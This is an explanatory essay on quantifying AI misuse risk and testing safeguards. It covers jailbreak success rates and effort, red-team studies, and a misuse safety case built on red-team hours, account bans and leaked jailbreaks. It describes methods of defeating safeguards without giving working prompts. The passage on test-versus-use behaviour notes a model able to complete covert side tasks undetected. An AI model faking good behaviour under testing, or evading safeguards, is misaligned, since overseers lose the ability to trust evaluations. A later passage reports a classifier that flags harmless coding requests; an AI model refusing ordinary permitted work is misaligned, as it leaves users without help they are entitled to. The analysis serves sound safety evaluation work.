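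Adversarial risk analysis is meant to account for both the attacker's choices and the analyst's uncertainty about them. The analyst assigns probabilities to what attackers want, know and can do, then works out their best move in each case to get a probability for each attack. For example, an analyst might think there is an 80% chance that the saboteurs will notice the hardened plant and all move to the waterworks, and a 20% chance that they will carry on as before. The forecast is then 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 7.5% = 9.5%. This is better than ignoring the possibility of a move, though the 80% is still a guess.

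None of these methods can supply the missing data on very large attacks. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Pentagon's JASON advisory panel discouraged attempts to predict attacks on the scale of 11 September because nobody can validate a model of rare events that have not occurred. The panel thought that data on smaller, more frequent attacks might help, but only if large and small attacks lie on a continuum.

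### Putting numbers on AI misuse

AI developers face the same difficulty with misuse. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes risk thresholds in its *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) as the most direct link between risk and its effects on society, but hard to implement at present. General-purpose models have too many uses and effects for anyone to estimate their risks reliably. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* therefore recommends using risk estimates to inform decisions, but not to determine them.

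*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), also from GovAI, gives an example of a possible threshold, under which a system would pose unacceptable risk if it had at least a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that killed 1,000 or more people. The paper offers this only as an illustration and does not claim that a safety case built on it would be sound.

To show directly that a model stays below such a limit, its developer would need to know how many people will try to misuse it. In their sketch, Buhl and colleagues avoid needing that number by arguing that the model is too weak to cause serious harm even if it tried, in which case the number of would-be attackers hardly matters. The argument fails once a model is capable enough to help attackers, and the developer has to rely on something else, such as the strength of the model's safeguards.

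Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to estimate the whole risk for nine kinds of cyberattack. Each of their models multiplies four inputs to get an expected annual loss: the number of attackers, how many attacks each attempts per year, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage if it does. They first used past cases and intelligence about attackers to estimate the loss with little or no use of AI. They then estimated how each input would change as AI systems scored higher on two tests of cyber skill, Cybench and BountyBench.

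Nine cybersecurity experts made estimates for one kind of attack, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. To produce estimates on a larger scale, the researchers had language models play the part of experts, and a human expert checked the results for implausible values. A computer then repeatedly drew values from the estimated ranges and combined them to produce a spread of possible losses instead of a single figure.

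In seven of the nine models, the AI systems available at the time increased the estimated risk. No single input explained the increase. The human experts disagreed more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chance of success, and their disagreement grew as the test tasks got harder. The simulated experts often predicted less uplift than the humans did and were less uncertain about it. It isn't clear that their narrower ranges are better, since the estimates can't be checked against attacks that haven't happened.

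Multiplying uncertain inputs also makes the total more uncertain. If an analyst thinks AI might leave each of the four inputs unchanged or as much as double it, the annual loss could stay the same or grow as much as sixteenfold. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage. They publish the numbers so that experts can see exactly where they disagree, which is hard when the estimates are words like "high" and "moderate".

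Researchers can measure some of these inputs by experiment. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. The participants worked alone on tasks that together modelled how to make a virus from a known genetic sequence. Seventy-six, chosen at random, could use the internet but not AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models of mid-2025, with safety classifiers turned off. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) without it.

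There were too few successes to show that AI made no difference. The 95% confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the success rate without AI to 2.6 times that rate. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The participants with AI also got further through the procedures and did better at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. The models often gave them incorrect DNA sequences and reagents, and newer models may make these errors less often.

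The trial measured how well people do when asked to try. AI could also change how many people try to make a dangerous virus, which the trial did not measure. If twice as many people tried and the success rate stayed the same, the risk would double. The number who try may depend as much on how useful people believe AI is as on how useful it actually is. During the trial, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those who had it became less convinced that it helped. If would-be attackers also overestimate AI's help, more of them may try.

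### When failures are not random

Numerical estimates can also go wrong without an adversary. Khlaaf argued in 2023 that failures of software and machine learning are systematic, whereas a part such as a pump bearing can fail at random, at a rate that can be estimated from past records. A software bug produces the same wrong result whenever the same conditions arise. A backup copy of the program will make the same mistake, so two copies of a medical model are not two independent barriers.

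This may seem hard to reconcile with Khlaaf's 2025 complaint, made with Myers West, that AI developers' safety claims lack quantified thresholds. If engineers cannot calculate a failure rate, it is unclear how they could show that a model meets a numerical limit.

The two positions are compatible if the threshold is a requirement and not a prediction. A developer who cannot show that a model meets the limit then has no safety case for that use. Engineers treat conventional software similarly. A higher safety integrity level requires stricter development and testing methods, even though nobody can calculate the failure rate of an undiscovered bug. Many of those methods do not work on trained models, so Khlaaf's position could rule out general-purpose models for safety-critical work. She may well accept that, given her doubts about whether AI agents can ever be fit for such work.

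Systematic failures can still have a measurable frequency in a particular setting. Suppose a medical model always gives the wrong advice for one unusual combination of symptoms, and one patient in 1,000 has that combination. Because patients arrive more or less at random, a hospital with enough past records can estimate the error rate at about one in 1,000. The estimate will hold as long as the hospital sees the same mix of patients. But someone who discovers the combination and can alter patients' records could make the model give the wrong advice to every patient.

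## Testing safeguards against accidents and against attackers

Suppose a chatbot has a filter meant to stop it from recommending dangerous combinations of drugs, and the filter fails on 0.1% of the inputs it should catch. If a million patients innocently ask questions that the filter should catch, about 1,000 will get a dangerous answer. Now suppose a poisoner wants one of those combinations and tries 1,000 wordings. If each has an independent 0.1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. To cut that chance to 1%, the developer would need a filter that fails about once in 100,000 such inputs.

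Testers can check the estimate for patients by sampling. If they pick 3,000 typical questions at random and the filter catches all of them, they can be 95% confident that it misses less than about 0.1% of such questions. But if 3,000 attacks fail, the testers know only that those attacks don't work, because the next attacker can try a different one.

Real attempts aren't independent, partly because attackers learn, so an attacker's true chance of success could be well above or below 63%. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a study for the research organisation FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) built attacks on four leading models from 67 known techniques. They called an attack universal if it worked more than 75% of the time in at least one dangerous field, such as chemical weapons or hacking. On xAI's Grok 4.5, 63 of 1,000 attacks (about 6%) were universal when a computer combined the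 techniques at random, compared with 385 of 500 (77%) when experts guided the combinations.

Attackers also share working jailbreaks, and anyone who copies one can skip the 1,000 tries. *Security Stress Test* (2026), also from FAR.AI, describes a public jailbreak for one DeepSeek model that worked unchanged on its successor.

Monitoring lowers an attacker's chance of success by limiting the number of tries. If the company bans an account after ten suspicious requests, a poisoner with one account has about a 1% chance of success, and would need 100 accounts to make 1,000 tries. Bans don't stop someone who has downloaded an open-weight model, because the company never sees the requests.

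### How much effort an attack takes

Testers often measure how long it takes to break a safeguard, since a failure rate reveals little about attackers. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two models, released six months apart, whose safeguards were meant to block help with biological weapons. An expert took 10 minutes to defeat the earlier model's safeguards, using a publicly known weakness. Defeating the later model's safeguards took more than seven hours and a new kind of attack. The institute expects a novice would need far longer. Even so, its testers had found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested.

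The improvement was uneven. On one model, the institute's experts needed five hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological requests but only 10 minutes for other requests. They needed 20 minutes for an open-weight model. More capable models weren't reliably harder to break. In data from a public competition, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness, and the institute thinks the effort developers put into their defences matters most.

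Newer results suggest that some developers now defend against hacking requests about as well. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute's red team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes what appears to be the same test, in which a jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied.

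Companies' safeguards still differ widely in strength. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues estimated that finding a universal jailbreak with their random search would cost an attacker about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but they did not test attacks that adapt to the target's responses. Published defences often do much worse against such attacks than in their authors' own tests. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* mentions a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

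Breaking a safeguard isn't always dangerous. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 when Anthropic released it, but the US government banned the model for two weeks over a narrower one, as The Decoder reported. Anthropic argued that the jailbreaks it had been shown gave attackers nothing that required its strongest model.

Anthropic has since proposed a scale from 0 to 4 for rating jailbreaks used for hacking. Assessors would consider how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to find. In one of Anthropic's examples, a jailbreak gets a model to find Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, when, the example assumes, no other tool could find the flaw. Today it would score zero, because every scanner detects it. The scores still depend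 on judgement, as Khlaaf complained of DREAD, but this scale at least starts from what an attacker gains.

### What red-teaming can show

Most of these tests are called red-teaming, a term AI researchers borrowed from security. Khlaaf objected in 2023 that they had changed its meaning. A security red team stages a realistic attack on an organisation to test whether its staff can detect and respond to it. AI researchers were probing a language model for harmful outputs and updating the model later. She thought this was boundary or stress testing, in which engineers try extreme or unusual inputs to discover unknown ways for a system to fail.

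At the chemical plant, engineers could stress-test the cooling pump by running it at full load in hot weather. They might learn that the bearing overheats, but not whether the night shift would notice an intruder. To learn that, the plant could hire testers to break into the control network without warning the operators. This would show whether the alarms work and how quickly the operators regain control, but almost nothing about the bearing. If the testers stopped after finding one way in, the engineers also wouldn't know how many other ways there were.

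Khlaaf's description still fits some AI red-teaming. Timm and colleagues ran a fixed collection of attacks that did not adapt to the target, much like a stress test. The description fits the AI Security Institute's work less well, because the institute's experts pose as attackers and invent new attacks when the old ones fail. OpenAI has given them prototypes of its safeguards and let them read the reasoning of its monitoring models so they could find weaknesses faster. The number of hours they need to find a weakness is a measure of security. Some testers also have a financial motive to succeed. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaking models from leading companies.

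But Khlaaf's main point still holds, because these exercises mostly test a model and its filters, not the company that runs them. OpenAI turned off some of its enforcement during the institute's tests so the experts could examine parts of the system separately. That is a good way to find weaknesses, but it can't show whether OpenAI's staff would have caught the attackers. A staged attack in the older sense would leave all the safeguards on, give the monitoring staff no warning, and time how long they took to ban the account and fix the weakness. Anthropic, for example, keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days partly so that it can investigate jailbreaks, and such an exercise could test whether its investigators find one.

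### From red-team hours to uplift

A developer can't tell from an expert's seven hours how many would-be attackers will give up. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, show how a developer could use such measurements to estimate risk. Their hypothetical developer has a model capable enough to help with a large-scale attack, so the argument has to rest on the safeguards. Shah and colleagues call this kind of argument a control safety case. The paper's safety case includes the numerical threshold that Khlaaf and Myers West found missing from other AI safety cases, though the developer may set it itself.

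The argument has five main steps, each of which depends on an assumption about attackers:

1. The developer decides which attackers to consider. Here they are novices with less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks on an attempt. This assumes that the model doesn't add much risk by helping anyone else, such as a skilled group or a government.
2. Specialists write a set of harmful requests. They have to assume that real attackers would want answers to similar ones.
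3. A red team tries to get the answers, and the developer records how many each tester obtains and how long it takes. The testers must be at least as skilled, well equipped and motivated as the novices. Clymer and colleagues would therefore pay them for succeeding and make sure they own no shares in the company.
4. The developer tests account bans separately, because testers who kept losing their accounts would have less time to look for jailbreaks. They keep their accounts, and the developer adds time to their results for each ban they would have received. Another team finds out how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account. The assumption is that real attackers would lose at least as much time, even though they can use illegal methods that the testers can't.
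5. An uplift model converts the lost time into risk. It assumes that attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards, and that the AI affects the risk only by changing how long an attempt takes.

In the last step, the developer multiplies the number of attempts per year by the average chance that an attempt succeeds and by the expected harm from a success. Suppose an attacker needs answers to *r* requests and would make *Q* requests a day. Getting the answers takes *r*/*Q* days without safeguards and *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days with them, where *E*(*r*) is the time spent evading the safeguards. An attacker who gets all the answers is as likely to succeed as one who faces no safeguards, but some attackers will give up before then.

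For example, suppose ten novices a year attempt an attack that requires 100 answers, and each makes two requests a day. Without safeguards, they need 50 days. If evading the safeguards takes another 60 days, they need 110. Suppose four of the ten would persist for 50 days but only one for 110, and anyone who gets all the answers has a 10% chance of success. The safeguards then reduce the expected number of successful attacks from 0.4 to 0.1 a year. If 0.05 attacks a year would be expected to succeed without AI, the model's uplift is 0.35 attacks a year without safeguards and 0.05 with them. The developer multiplies the uplift with safeguards by the expected harm per attack and compares the result with the threshold.

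Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of the model's assumptions are false, but think developers can compensate with cautious estimates. Compensating is hardest for the assumption that attempts are independent. If someone publishes a universal jailbreak, the time every attacker needs to evade the safeguards can fall to almost nothing, and the uplift in the example would rise sevenfold, to 0.35. The number of attempts is another weak point, because attack frequency is hard to estimate and the uplift model holds it fixed even if AI encourages more people to try.

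To deal with leaked jailbreaks, the red team keeps testing after release and searches for jailbreaks in places such as social media and black markets. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the threshold, the developer has a month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden leak with example figures, and the risk took three months to reach the threshold. A month would be quick enough in that case, but only because the simulated attackers need a long time to do harm. They leave faster attacks as an open problem, and some cyberattacks could well take less than a month.

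The safety case also depends on the model behaving the same way in tests as in use. Clymer and colleagues thought this reasonable in 2025, partly because models didn't seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to survive safety testing. That reason is weaker now, because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 ranks Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models the company has tested at completing covert side tasks without detection. Their other reason, that a misaligned model would be unlikely to have goals that involve helping novices cause mass harm, still has some force.

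### Signs of a poor assessment

An assessor should be wary of a benchmark average offered as proof of security. OpenAI reports that its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of hacking jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the model's refusals, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have an 83% chance of at least one success. The refusal rate also doesn't account for the classifiers and monitoring that OpenAI uses alongside refusals. It would be more useful to know how long the best attack took and on which topic the safeguards were weakest.

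Passing an attack exercise is also poor evidence that a model is reliable. A model could resist expert attackers for weeks and still tell an honest patient to take the wrong dose. Stronger defences can make a model less useful to ordinary people. After the Fable 5 ban, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but The Decoder notes that it also flags more harmless requests during everyday coding. A company choosing a coding assistant would need to test it on its own programmers' requests and count wrongful refusals as well as wrong answers.

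The third sign is the lack of a plan to retest when attackers change their methods. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that it had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1. That statement reflects what testers knew at the time. OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, and planned to keep searching after release. A good plan specifies who will keep looking, what would trigger a new assessment and how soon the company must act on the result. Some retesting takes little effort. DeepSeek could have tried the old jailbreak once on its new model before release and discovered that it still worked.
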